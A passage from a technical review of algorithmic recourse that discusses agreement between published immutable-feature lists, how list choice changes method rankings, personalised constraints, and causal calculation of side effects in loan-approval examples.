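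The Adult lists from Pawelczyk and colleagues and *A multi-criteria approach* provide a real example. We apply both lists to the 14 features that Brughmans and colleagues count, and treat every feature that a list doesn't fix as free.

| | Fixed in *A multi-criteria approach* | Free in *A multi-criteria approach* |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by Pawelczyk and colleagues | 2 (sex, race) | 1 (age) |
| Free for Pawelczyk and colleagues | 1 (native country) | 10 |

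The lists agree on 12 of 14 features, so pₒ = 12/14 = 0.857. Each list fixes 3 features and frees 11. By chance, both would fix a given feature with probability 3/14 × 3/14 and both would free it with probability 11/14 × 11/14. These add up to pₑ = 0.663, which gives

κ = (0.857 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.58

The lists agree on 86% of features, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only a little over halfway between 0 (chance) and 1 (complete agreement). The correction can be much larger. If one list fixed only age and another fixed only race, they would also agree on 12 of 14 features, but kappa would be −0.08.

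Agreement is lower when Pawelczyk and colleagues' list is compared with *GeCo*'s. *GeCo*'s rules don't mention race, which leaves 13 features to compare. The lists agree on 9 of them, or 69%, and kappa is 0.16. This calculation counts age as free in *GeCo*, although *GeCo*'s rules only let it increase.

With so few features, a single entry has a large effect on kappa. If *A multi-criteria approach* had also fixed age, kappa for the first pair would have been 0.81 instead of 0.58. Anyone reporting kappa should therefore also name the disputed features. They should compare features rather than encoded columns, because native country can take up dozens of columns, and a comparison by column would count one disagreement dozens of times.

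For lists with three classes, weighted kappa can treat some disagreements as worse than others. If a credit score is immutable in one list and mutable but non-actionable in another, that might count as half a disagreement. If race is actionable in one list and immutable in another, that might count as a full one. The choice of weights is a judgement, so papers should report them.

### How a list can reverse a ranking

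An example from Brughmans and colleagues shows how these differences can affect a comparison of methods. They used ten methods to explain a low-income prediction for one person in the Adult dataset, a 26-year-old widow who works in craft and repair for a local government. Nine methods found a counterfactual. The table shows four of the nine counterfactuals and counts the changes that two published lists forbid.

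| Method | Features changed | Forbidden by *A multi-criteria approach* | Forbidden by *GeCo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | Marital status, relationship, sex, age, both education features | 1 | 3 |
| NICE (basic version) | Race, age, census weight, capital gain, hours, native country | 2 | 1 |
| What-If Tool | Marital status, relationship, race, age, census weight, occupation, native country | 2 | 3 |
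| DiCE | Age, capital gain | 0 | 0 |

SEDC does better than NICE under the first list and worse under the second, although the counterfactuals are the same. The first list includes race and native country, both of which NICE changed, but only one feature that SEDC changed, sex. *GeCo*'s list adds marital status and relationship, both of which SEDC changed. Adding race to *GeCo*'s list would raise NICE's count to 2, still lower than SEDC's 3. DiCE does best of the four under both lists. Because this example covers only one person, it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often.

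Across many people, changing a single entry can be enough. Let L be the set of fixed features, and let rⱼ(A) be the share of method A's counterfactuals that change feature j. The average number of forbidden changes per counterfactual is then

V(A) = sum of rⱼ(A) over all features j in L

Fixing one more feature, k, adds rₖ(A) to method A's score and rₖ(B) to method B's. If A was ahead, B overtakes it when

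rₖ(A) − rₖ(B) > V(B) − V(A)

In an invented example, each method produces 100 counterfactuals and the list fixes sex and race. Method A changes sex twice and race three times, so V(A) = 0.05. Method B changes sex 12 times and race eight times, so V(B) = 0.20, and A looks four times better. But A also changes age in 40 counterfactuals and B in only 10. Once age is on the list, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.30. The ranking reverses because the difference in how often they change age, 0.30, is larger than A's original lead of 0.15.

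Gaps of this size do occur. Age is the only feature that Pawelczyk and colleagues fix in Give Me Some Credit, so each method's score there is how often it changed age. With a neural network, the scores range from 0.17 for Growing Spheres, which samples at random around the original record, to 0.99 for one version of FACE, which looks for a path through existing records. If Pawelczyk and colleagues had left age free, all these counterfactuals would have scored zero.

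Many methods use the feature list when they search for counterfactuals, so they would find different ones under a different list. A full comparison therefore has to rerun these methods as well as rescore the old counterfactuals.

No study appears to have rerun a benchmark with several published lists and compared the rankings. The closest evidence is Kothari and colleagues' comparison of search tools given rules of varying detail. DiCE broke the full rules less often than the tool from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, but its lead shrank from 45 percentage points to six once both tools had rules about direction. The gap depended so heavily on the rules that changes in the ranking of closely matched methods seem likely when the list changes.

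### A procedure for a shared list

Researchers could agree more if they maintained one public file for each dataset. The file should first define the dataset's columns, because a feature list for one version of Adult may not fit another. It should then state the purpose, the actor and the time horizon and, for each feature, give a class, any limits and a reason. The following example entry, for marital status in Adult, uses invented ratings.

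| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Columns | Every column that encodes marital status |
| Purpose and actor | Advice to a loan applicant |
| Time horizon | Five years |
| Class | Immutable |
| Kind of reason | Ethical |
| Reason | A lender should not advise marriage or divorce |
| Ratings | Immutable: 5; actionable: 2 |
| Main objection | People do marry, and the model uses this feature |
| Permissive alternative | Actionable, but nobody can return to "never married" |
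| Version | 1.1; permissive alternative added |

Recording the kind of reason makes later disagreements easier to resolve. Someone who thinks five years is too long can change the time horizon and review only the entries that depend on it, without reopening the argument about marriage.

Several people should rate each feature, including domain experts and people affected by the decisions. A loan officer will know how soon a repaid debt shows up in a credit file, while applicants will know that working ten more hours a week may be impossible for someone who cares for a parent. A shared list can't account for every such personal difference, but it can at least avoid assuming that everyone has time to work more.

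The raters should work separately at first, because agreement reached after a discussion may only show that one person was persuasive. The organisers can then calculate kappa or, with more than two raters, a related statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for missing ratings. Next, they can bring the raters together to discuss the disputed features and ask them to rate those features again. They should publish the ratings from both rounds, because a feature on which the raters split five to two deserves a different kind of trust from one on which all seven agree, even if both end up in the same class.

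Each list also needs a version number, and researchers should choose a version before they run their experiments. Otherwise they could try several lists and report only the results that favour their own method. If they also publish their counterfactuals, others can rescore them when a new version comes out.

Raters will still disagree about some features, so studies should report results under both a strict and a permissive list. The strict list fixes every feature that at least one rater would fix for a stated reason, and the permissive list fixes only those that all raters would fix. As a rough illustration, treating each of the four published Adult lists as one rater's choices gives a strict list that fixes age, sex, race, marital status, relationship and native country, and a permissive list that fixes only sex.

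For the widow in Adult, the What-If Tool's counterfactual makes five forbidden changes under the strict list and none under the permissive one. CFproto, a method that steers its search towards typical examples of the desired class, makes four under the strict list and one under the permissive one. Which of the two does better depends on the list, so a careful paper would not rank them on this measure. One version of NICE changes only her capital gain, which neither list forbids, so neither of the other methods does better than it under either list.

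A permissive list that leaves race free to change is a poor basis for advice. This list leaves race free because two of the four published lists don't mention it, which is a reason to ask raters about every feature rather than merge existing lists automatically.

### The case against a single list

The most serious objection to a single list is that it gives power to whoever writes it. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with at least 50 points. Applicants get one point for every $1,000 of income, and white applicants get ten more. If two applicants each earn $38,000, a white applicant has 48 points and needs another $2,000 of income, while a Black applicant has 38 points and needs another $12,000. If the list marks race as unchangeable, the bank will tell both applicants to earn more without mentioning race to either.

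Results from Brughmans and colleagues suggest that an organisation could easily hide a feature even without a list. They applied ten counterfactual methods and two other kinds of explanation to two models on each of 40 datasets, producing 192,000 explanations. For each prediction, they measured the share of features that someone could keep out of the explanation by choosing among the methods. With the ten counterfactual methods, this share averaged 99.6% for both types of model, and 100% on the Adult dataset.

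This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a feature counts as avoidable unless every method changes it. A single method that changes few features can therefore push the share close to 100%. In the widow's case, the version of NICE that changes only capital gain leaves out 13 of her 14 features. Short explanations are usually desirable, and leaving out a feature does not by itself indicate bad faith.

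The risk remains when the two sides have different interests, as a bank and an applicant it has refused do. Six of the nine counterfactuals for the widow change her race or sex, and a bank that wanted to avoid those subjects could choose one of the other three. Some of the changes to race or sex may be unnecessary, since some methods return whole records of other people. An auditor would still want to check them, but the bank could hide them.

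One can also choose a method to emphasise a feature, though this is harder. On average, 62% to 63% of a dataset's features appeared in at least one of the ten counterfactuals. The share ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets, and was higher for methods that aim for plausible records than for those that aim only for small changes. The type of model made little difference.

Brughmans and colleagues varied the method but not the list of fixed features, so their results don't measure how much someone could hide by fixing features. Fixing a feature has a more certain effect than choosing among methods. An organisation that chooses among methods can hide race only if at least one method leaves it out, but putting race on the list removes it from every explanation that obeys the list. The organisation can also defend fixing race as ordinary good practice, because advice to change race is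 useless.

The study recommends that organisations disclose which explanation method they use, which measure it optimises and how they choose the explanation that a person receives. They should also disclose the feature list. The study suggests that the person affected should ideally choose among explanations, but acknowledges that several unfamiliar options could overwhelm people. For feature lists, a practical compromise is to let applicants see which features the bank treats as fixed and challenge individual entries.

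Disclosure alone wouldn't reveal that the invented model adds points for white applicants. An auditor would need a separate list that allows race and other sensitive features to change. The auditor could also compare the advice given to similar applicants from different groups. Even with race fixed, a $12,000 target for one applicant and a $2,000 target for the other would reveal the problem.

A single list has other drawbacks. Developers may tune their methods to its rules, so that good scores no longer carry over to other rules. A list written for lenders in one country may also be wrong in another, where the law protects different characteristics or old debts disappear from credit files sooner.

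Having no shared list is worse for research, though, because each team can choose the rules for judging its own method. Researchers can get most of the benefit of a standard by sharing the format and column definitions while keeping separate lists for advice and audit. A lender that publishes results under the advice list should have to let an independent party run the audit.

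## Allowing for differences between individuals

In the worked example from Adult, the action set lets a 33-year-old executive finish a bachelor's degree in three years while she works. Another woman with an identical record may have no time to study, but a search would return the same advice for both.

The fact that separates the two women isn't in the data, so a more careful list wouldn't solve this. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a loan applicant whom a bank advises to cut monthly expenses. The expenses are high because of a recent disabling illness that the applicant's profile doesn't show, so the bank can find out about it only by asking.

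### Hard limits and preferences

An applicant's answer may contain hard limits, which rule out certain changes for that person, and preferences, which indicate how difficult one possible change is compared with another. For example, someone might be able to raise their income easily, but by 10% at most, and their savings by 50%, but only with great difficulty. A search must never break a hard limit, but it can override a preference if the alternatives are even more difficult.

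*From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, which Budde, Majumdar and colleagues published in April 2026, puts both into the recourse problem. In the notation used so far, it becomes

minimise cost_u(a; x) over a, subject to f(x′) = +1, a ∈ A_u(x) and x′ ∈ P

Here u is the person, and x′ is their record after the action a and its effects on other features. P is the set of plausible records. The person's hard limits reduce the shared action set A(x) to a personal one, A_u(x). The cost accounts for their preferences by multiplying the squared change in each feature by a personal weight.

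The applicant supplies this information before the search begins, in one of three ways. They can sort the features into those they can and cannot change, rank the ones they can change by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. A formula converts a rank or score s, where 1 is easiest, into a weight:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × ((s − 1) / (s_max − 1))^α

With four ranked features and weights from 1 to 7, α = 1 gives weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7. With α = 2, the weights are about 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7, which puts most of the penalty on the feature that is hardest to change. The applicant chooses the ranking, but the developer chooses α, so the weights only approximate what the applicant meant.

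### What personal limits do to recourse

Budde and colleagues tested this on two datasets. Loan is an artificial dataset modelled on German Credit, with known causal equations and four actionable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Give Me Some Credit contains real applicants, but its true equations are unknown, so the researchers used a neural network to approximate them from an assumed causal graph. Neither dataset records what people can change, so they drew each person's limits and preferences at random.

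They used two search methods on Loan. A grid search used the true equations and accepted only counterfactuals that were at least as probable, given the data, as the person's original record. A faster method, iCARMA, used trained neural networks and penalised less probable records instead of rejecting them. Plausibility in the table is the share of people whose counterfactual is at least as probable as their original record, so it is always 100% for the grid search.

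| Features each person can change | Grid search: validity | Grid search: cost | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausibility | iCARMA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 0.073 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% | 0.076 |

Removing two of the four features left almost half of the people without acceptable advice from the grid search, but most of them still had a way to get approved. Dropping the plausibility requirement raised validity with two features from 53.9% to 99.4%. The requirement is strict, since someone with a very typical record must move to another that is at least as typical. With only one feature, dropping the requirement raised validity to 87.6%, so the search still found no route for about one person in eight.

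The averages in the cost column barely rise as people lose options, but they cover only valid recommendations. With one feature, the grid search's average of 0.077 excludes the 78% of people who received none. Without the plausibility requirement, many of those people received recommendations, and the average cost rose to 0.135.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, giving each person a random number of changeable features reduced iCARMA's validity from 88.0% to 75.3% and its plausibility from 95.6% to 88.6%. Average cost fell slightly, from 0.579 to 0.549.

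Preferences alone reduced validity less. When people on Loan ranked all four features and ruled none out, the grid search's validity stayed at 95.9%, and iCARMA's stayed above 99%. With α = 1, iCARMA also advised only 2.9% of people to change a least-preferred feature, instead of 85.2%. But its plausibility fell from 88.6% to 53.2%, almost as far as when people could change only two features. The grid search still advised 44.3% of people to change a least-preferred feature. If someone can't change a feature, ranking it last won't rule it out, so a questionnaire needs a separate "I can't change this" option.

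The researchers also looked at differences between groups on Loan. They let each person change only two features. People with a "privileged" profile could usually change income and savings, while the others could usually change the loan's amount and duration. The researchers also added a race attribute that affected nothing else in the data. When everyone could change all four features, women received more demanding and less plausible advice than men. The gap grew when each person could change only two, even if the profiles were assigned at random, and it grew more when the top quarter of earners received the privileged profile.

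When 90% of white people but only 5% of non-white people received that profile, differences by race appeared as well, and non-white women fared worst. The study shows these gaps in a graph without giving figures. Because the researchers invented the profiles, the results don't measure the size of such gaps among real applicants. They do show that an audit using only a shared list could miss such gaps.

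### Other ways to obtain the information

Asking users for a feasible range captures limits that a ranking can't, such as a maximum rise of 10% in income. Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, let the user choose which features may change and set a range for each. For example, they count a counterfactual as non-actionable if its mortgage value lies outside the user's range, even if the model would approve it.

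De Toni and colleagues object that people can rarely express their preferences as numbers. This objection applies more strongly to asking for costs than to asking for limits. In *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization*, Koh, Kim and Jo (2024) had participants customise their own recourse. According to Budde and colleagues' summary, participants benefited more from forbidding changes or setting ranges than from assigning priorities. Setting limits reduced frustration, and setting priorities took more mental effort.

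Another approach is to ask nothing and offer several options that suit different kinds of people. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, generate 1,000 possible cost functions for each person. Each function gives a change a cost between 0 and 1, or an infinite cost if the person can't make it. The search then looks for a set of options S that minimises

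the average, over all sampled cost functions, of the cost of the cheapest option in S

Suppose one sampled person can study but not work longer hours, and another can work longer hours but not study. Offering only a degree makes the average cost infinite because the second person cannot study, while offering both options gives each person one they can act on.

On Adult, this approach satisfied 75.8% of simulated users, meaning that their lowest-cost option had a total cost below 1. The tool from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* satisfied 49.9%. DiCE satisfied only 2.5%, although 97.9% of its counterfactuals were valid. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers drew the test users from the same distribution that the method used in its search. They report that the method also worked when the two distributions differed, but both distributions still reflected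 the researchers' assumptions about what people find difficult.

A system can also learn from an applicant's choices. De Toni and colleagues show the applicant two to four plans, ask which one they prefer, and update an estimate of their costs. In the more realistic version of their method, the probability of choosing plan I from a set is

exp(−λC(I)) / sum of exp(−λC(J)) over all plans J in the set

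where C is the plan's cost to that person and λ sets how reliably they choose the cheaper plan. With λ = 1 and two plans costing 2 and 3, the person picks the cheaper one 73% of the time. One odd answer therefore doesn't mislead the system for good.

After ten such questions, the method found valid recourse for nearly all simulated users on Adult, at an average cost of 147. FARE, the non-interactive method it builds on, found it for 90%, at an average cost of 286. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) criticises the method for needing a causal graph, which is rarely available. But when De Toni and colleagues removed every link from their graph, validity on Adult stayed at 99% and the average cost rose only to 173.

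In *HARE*, Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues (2025) use both accepted and rejected suggestions as feedback, which they can add to any existing search method. They argue that people judge complete outcomes better than separate features. In their example, an applicant who says she would rather change her income than her credit score may be told to raise her income from 100 to 150. If she saw the alternatives, she might prefer an income of 110 and a credit score of 25 instead of 20. Her first answer was sincere, but she didn't know how much extra income it would require.

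Asking people to choose between plans is a good way to learn their preferences but an inefficient way to find their hard limits. An applicant who can't move house may have to reject several plans before the system stops suggesting a move, when one direct question would have been enough. It makes sense to ask about limits first, then use choices to refine the estimate of how hard the other changes are for that person.

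### Whether distance matches people's judgements

Most search methods use distance as a stand-in for effort. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima tested this assumption in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* with 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. In the summer of 2023, the participants submitted their own details for an imaginary application, and all were refused. Each then rated five suggestions, some requiring small changes and others large ones. The researchers measured distance both as the number of features changed and as the total size of the changes.

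Neither measure was related to whether participants found a suggestion a reasonable explanation for the refusal. Some distrusted very small changes, including one participant who was told to go from junior college to university and answered "That's it?" Willingness to act fell as the distance grew, then levelled off. Distance is therefore useful for identifying very easy advice but not much help in choosing between two demanding plans. Ratings also varied between individuals in ways that distance didn't explain.

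Participants may have had good reason to doubt the suggestions, which weakens the finding about reasonableness. A fixed rule about income determined the refusals, but the suggestions came from the profiles of people who earned more and never mentioned income. The finding about willingness to act is less affected, but it is based on what participants said they would do, not what they did.

The study also gives a rare estimate of how often a shared list fails. The researchers left out features such as gender and birthplace and didn't let education or years of service decrease, but 72 of the 1,810 suggestions (4%) still included a change that the participant called immutable. The share of unusable suggestions may be higher, because people can consider a change possible in principle but have no realistic way to make it. One suggestion, for example, was to go from ordinary employee to company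 president.

In a follow-up with 534 participants, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima found that people who initially rejected the decision also rated the advice as less reasonable and less actionable. A low actionability rating may therefore reflect anger at the refusal as well as what the person is able to do.

Asking other people what someone could realistically change is no substitute for asking that person. Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 135 respondents whether a stranger called Charlie could realistically follow advice from two methods. One method kept gender and race fixed and didn't let age decrease, while Wachter and colleagues' original method had no such rules. Respondents found the first method's advice significantly more realistic on a student dataset but not on Adult, where the original method often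 just made Charlie older. The researchers suggest that respondents accepted this because people age without doing anything. Respondents also couldn't know about Charlie's health, savings or family.

### Adding personal constraints to a benchmark

A benchmark should keep the shared list as a minimum and add personal constraints to it. Each test record would come with one or more profiles that rule out changes to some features or narrow their allowed ranges. A profile for the executive might rule out study, so a counterfactual in which she has a degree at 36 would satisfy the shared rules but violate her profile. No profile could make race changeable or let age decrease. Benchmark designers should publish the profiles so that every method is tested on the same people, and report results separately for people with many options and people with few.

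A benchmark should also check, by exhaustive search where possible, whether each person has any permitted route to approval. Otherwise, a method that correctly finds no recourse for someone looks the same as one that missed an existing route.

The main objection is that simulated people may not resemble real ones. Budde and colleagues removed up to three of four features at random, while Tominaga and colleagues' participants called few of the suggested changes impossible. Real limits probably also cluster, since someone with little money may have little free time too. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating how difficult each change is. Methods based on the Bradley-Terry model, which infers difficulty from pairwise comparisons, did best, but only when language models supplied many of the judgements. *Learning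 Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) had proposed using this model with human answers. Language models make such data cheap to collect, but their judgements don't show what a particular applicant can afford.

Simulated profiles are still good enough to test whether a method obeys the limits it is given, but not to estimate how many real applicants would get usable advice. That estimate requires recorded profiles, which researchers could collect by asking participants to enter their own details and mark what they can't change before seeing any suggestions. Participants could then rate the advice with a questionnaire such as the one in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), whose ratings agreed with a separate group's comparisons. Even a few hundred recorded profiles would show whether the simulated limits are far too strict or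 too loose.

The other objection is that answering questions burdens applicants. Sorting four features takes four answers, and De Toni and colleagues' method takes up to ten. Kancheti and colleagues allow 30 comparisons, and say that HIP-CORE, an earlier method, requires more than 300 numerical ratings. Budde and colleagues quote a warning from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often and have the least time and energy to pursue it. Questions can also intrude on privacy, although a bank needs to know only that an applicant can't cut expenses, not that illness is the reason.

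Long questionnaires are a bigger problem in real lending than in a benchmark, which can pay volunteers for their time. But a benchmark should still count the answers each method needs from a person and report its results with no answers, a few and many. A method that needs 30 answers to beat one that needs four may be worse for applicants.

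## Working out what else changes when one feature changes

A counterfactual specifies a final value for every feature, but an action sets only some of them. The others may change in the meantime, as Alice's age does while she studies, so an applicant who follows the advice may not end up with the values the counterfactual specified.

Karimi and colleagues therefore recommend searching over actions and predicting the result of each. They model an action as an intervention that sets one or more features to chosen values, while every other feature still follows its own equation in the structural causal model. Earlier methods found the nearest counterfactual and treated its differences from the original record as the changes to make. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making those changes produces the counterfactual only if the changed features affect no other features.

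An applicant could try to keep the other features fixed, but that takes effort too. If a raise would normally increase her savings, she would have to spend the extra money to keep them the same. Sometimes keeping a feature fixed isn't practical. In another of the paper's examples, a model recommends moving a rice paddy uphill to increase its yield. If the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of height, the move may not improve the predicted yield.

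### The three-step calculation

The paper's loan example has two features, salary and savings, given here in thousands of dollars. The applicant has a salary of 75 and savings of 25, and the bank approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225

Her score is 75 + 125 = 200, which is 25 too low. If the features were independent, she would need a salary of 100 or savings of 30. But in this example people save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount u that the bank doesn't observe:

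savings := 0.3 × salary + u

The effect of a raise can then be calculated in three steps, which come from Judea Pearl's work on causality:

1. Infer the unobserved factors. Her record gives 25 = 0.3 × 75 + u, so u = 2.5.
2. Set the changed feature. Her salary becomes a new value, s, while u and the savings equation stay the same.
3. Recompute the effects. Her savings become 0.3s + 2.5.

The bank approves her if s + 5 × (0.3s + 2.5) is at least 225, so the lowest salary that gets her approved is s = 85. At that salary, her savings rise to 28 and her score is 85 + 5 × 28 = 225. She needs a raise of 10, rather than the 25 she would need if her savings stayed the same.

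The first step makes the prediction specific to her. Without u, the equation would predict savings of 25.5 at a salary of 85, and a score of only 212.5. When the unobserved factor is simply added on, as it is here, one formula combines the three steps for any feature that the person doesn't act on:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ(pa′ᵢ) − fᵢ(paᵢ)

The feature's new value is its old value plus the change in the value predicted from its causes. Her savings become 25 + (25.5 − 22.5) = 28.

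The result also depends on whether an action adds to existing causes or replaces them. Suppose her salary rises by 5 to 80, and her family gives her 2.5. If she keeps saving as before, her savings are 0.3 × 80 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 29, and her score is 225. If the program instead fixes her savings at 27.5, the old amount plus the gift, they no longer depend on her salary, and her score is 217.5. Karimi and colleagues say that the choice of calculation should depend on what the feature means. For example, an insulin injection adds to what the body already produces, while a climate-controlled greenhouse overrides the effect of the outside temperature.

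They also tested the approach on the German Credit dataset. For a 32-year-old male applicant who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual required waiting six years. The search over interventions produced a recommendation to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, actions taken from the nearest counterfactual required on average 39% more effort than the best interventions for a logistic regression model and 65% more for a decision tree.

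The new search was bound to do at least as well, because it looks for the easiest successful action among all those allowed. Only the amount of effort saved is informative, and it depends on equations that the researchers fitted to the data by linear regression. If those equations are wrong, the easier action may not work.

Backtracking counterfactuals, the subject of *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), are causal but don't represent actions. They keep every equation intact and describe how the unobserved factors would have had to differ for the outcome to change. For the loan applicant, one such counterfactual sets u to 7.5, which gives her savings of 30 on the same salary. This shows that a thriftier person with her salary would have got the loan, but not what she could do now to get it.

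### Side effects that make advice fail

In the loan example, the side effect helps the applicant. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* gives an example in which it works against her. The bank approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If the two were independent, raising her income by 0.5 would be enough. But if her spending rises by α for every unit of extra income, she needs a raise of

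0.5 / (1 − α)

With α = 0.5 she needs a raise of 1, twice as much as the simpler calculation suggests. With α = 0.8 she needs 2.5. If α is 1 or more, no raise will help, because she spends all the extra income.

An action can also change two features at once without either affecting the other. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. An applicant told that she needs a higher income may move to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment. If she waits for a raise instead, her length of employment grows in the meantime, so a smaller raise may be enough.

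Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score is income in thousands of dollars plus 10 points for each year in the current job, and the lender requires 85. The applicant earns $50,000 and has been in her job for three years.

| Situation | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 3 | 80 | Refused |
| Counterfactual: earn 5 more | 55 | 3 | 85 | Approved |
| New job that pays 5 more | 55 | 0 | 55 | Refused |
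| Raise of 2.5 after three months | 52.5 | 3.25 | 85 | Approved |

The new job gives her the income that the counterfactual specified, but leaves her further from approval than before. She could also get approved by staying in her old job for six months without a raise. Barocas and colleagues point out that if earning a raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well wait.

An equation linking length of employment to income wouldn't solve this problem, because the same increase in income can come from a new job or a raise. The model needs to represent those actions separately and include how each affects both features. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that one action may change several features, but leave such cases to later work. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating changes in income and career together, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic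 situation.

### Correlation, causal graphs and full equations

Predicting the side effects of changing a feature requires knowing how features affect each other, not just which ones tend to occur together. A causal graph shows these relationships as arrows from causes to effects, and structural equations add the size of each effect and the role of unobserved factors.

| What is known | In the loan example | What it can answer |
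|---|---|---|
| Correlation | People with higher salaries have more savings | What do people who earn 85 typically have in savings? |
| Causal graph | Salary affects savings, but not the reverse | Which features could a raise change? |
| Causal graph and suitable data | As above, with records of many people | What would average savings be if everyone in a group earned 85? |
| Full equations | savings := 0.3 × salary + u | What would this applicant's savings be if she earned 85? |

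Using a correlation as if it were a causal effect can produce bad advice. In the data that Karimi and colleagues simulated for the loan example, people with an extra $1,000 in savings earn about $3,100 more on average. A program that used this correlation would predict that depositing about $3,100 would raise the applicant's savings to $28,100 and her salary to $84,600, just enough for approval. But the deposit wouldn't change her salary, so her score would be about 215 and the bank would refuse her again.

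Checking that the counterfactual resembles the training data wouldn't reveal the mistake. A salary of 84.6 with savings of 28.1 is an ordinary combination, almost the same as the record she would reach with a raise to 85, but a deposit can't produce it. A deposit of 5 would give her savings of 30 on a salary of 75, which is enough for approval. Her savings would then be three standard deviations above what the simulation predicts for her salary, so the same check might reject this record even though she can reach it.

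Tests of causal consistency, such as those in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, therefore have to account for which feature the person changed directly. If she gets a raise, her savings should change with her salary, but if she deposits money, her savings can rise without any change in salary.

Williams and colleagues treat the original record and the counterfactual as related draws from the same data distribution, which keeps the counterfactuals realistic. The distribution alone doesn't show which features cause which, so for a feature such as a credit score, they also specify which features cause it and predict it from them.

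With a causal graph, researchers can estimate the average effect of an action from ordinary records, provided that no hidden factor influences several features at once. For example, if rich parents helped people both find well-paid jobs and build up savings, comparing people with different salaries would overstate how much a raise increases savings.

An average effect may still be wrong for an individual. In the loan example, people with a salary of 90 have average savings of 27, which gives a score of exactly 225. Based on this average, the applicant would be advised to earn 90, but she needs only 85 because she saves more than most people. Someone with the applicant's salary but savings of only 20 would have u = −2.5 and would need to earn 95, so the same advice would fail for her.

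### Why data alone cannot guarantee success

It might seem that enough data would eventually reveal the right equations. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* shows why this isn't so. Suppose, to make its example concrete, that X is 1 if someone has taken a training course and 0 otherwise, and that a lender approves anyone with a score W of at least 1. The unobserved factor U follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Two models could produce the scores:

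- Model A: W = X + U for everyone.
- Model B: W = X + U for people who haven't taken the course, and W = X − U for people who have.

Because U is equally likely to be positive or negative, the two models give the same distribution of scores as each other, both among people who took the course and among those who didn't. Even a randomised trial of the course couldn't distinguish them. But if someone scores 0.5 without the course, her U is 0.5, and model A predicts that she would score 1.5 with it, while model B predicts 0.5. The lender would therefore approve her under model A and refuse her under model B.

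Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. Without the true structural equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action that affects other features will work, whatever the amount or type of data. Even the true equations aren't always enough, because a person's record may be consistent with several values of an unobserved factor.

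This result rules out a guarantee, but some models are still more believable than others. Model B implies that the course turns the strongest people into the weakest. A teacher could reasonably dismiss that, but would be relying on knowledge of how courses work rather than the data.

### When the equations are uncertain

If a method can't guarantee that an action will work, it can still look for actions that are likely to. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose two ways to do this, both assuming a known causal graph and no hidden common causes.

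One estimates the outcome for the individual. It assumes that each feature equals some unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to many possible functions, then gives a range of outcomes for each action. The search accepts an action only if

average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

where 0.5 is the model's approval threshold and γ sets the level of caution. If an action leads to an average score of 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.04, it fails when γ = 2, because the requirement is then 0.58.

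If the estimated range of outcomes is correct, this rule guarantees a minimum chance that an accepted action will lead to approval. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, that chance is at least 80% when γ = 2 and at least 86% when γ = 2.5.

The other approach uses neural networks to estimate how an action would affect a group of people who match the applicant on every feature that the action can't change, without assuming a form for the equations. As in the example with a salary of 90, the recommended change has to suit the group and may be too large or too small for the individual.

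The researchers compared these approaches with two simpler ones that fit a single set of equations and treat it as correct. They used three artificial three-feature models and a seven-feature loan model based loosely on German Credit. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that worked under the true equations. Cost is the size of the recommended change as a percentage of each feature's range.

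| Method | Linear | Non-linear, added noise | Noise not simply added | Loan | Cost on loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Single linear fit | 100% | 54% | 98% | 19% | 15.4 |
| Single flexible fit | 90% | 91% | 70% | 41% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Group average | 89% | 98% | 100% | 94% | 23.7 |

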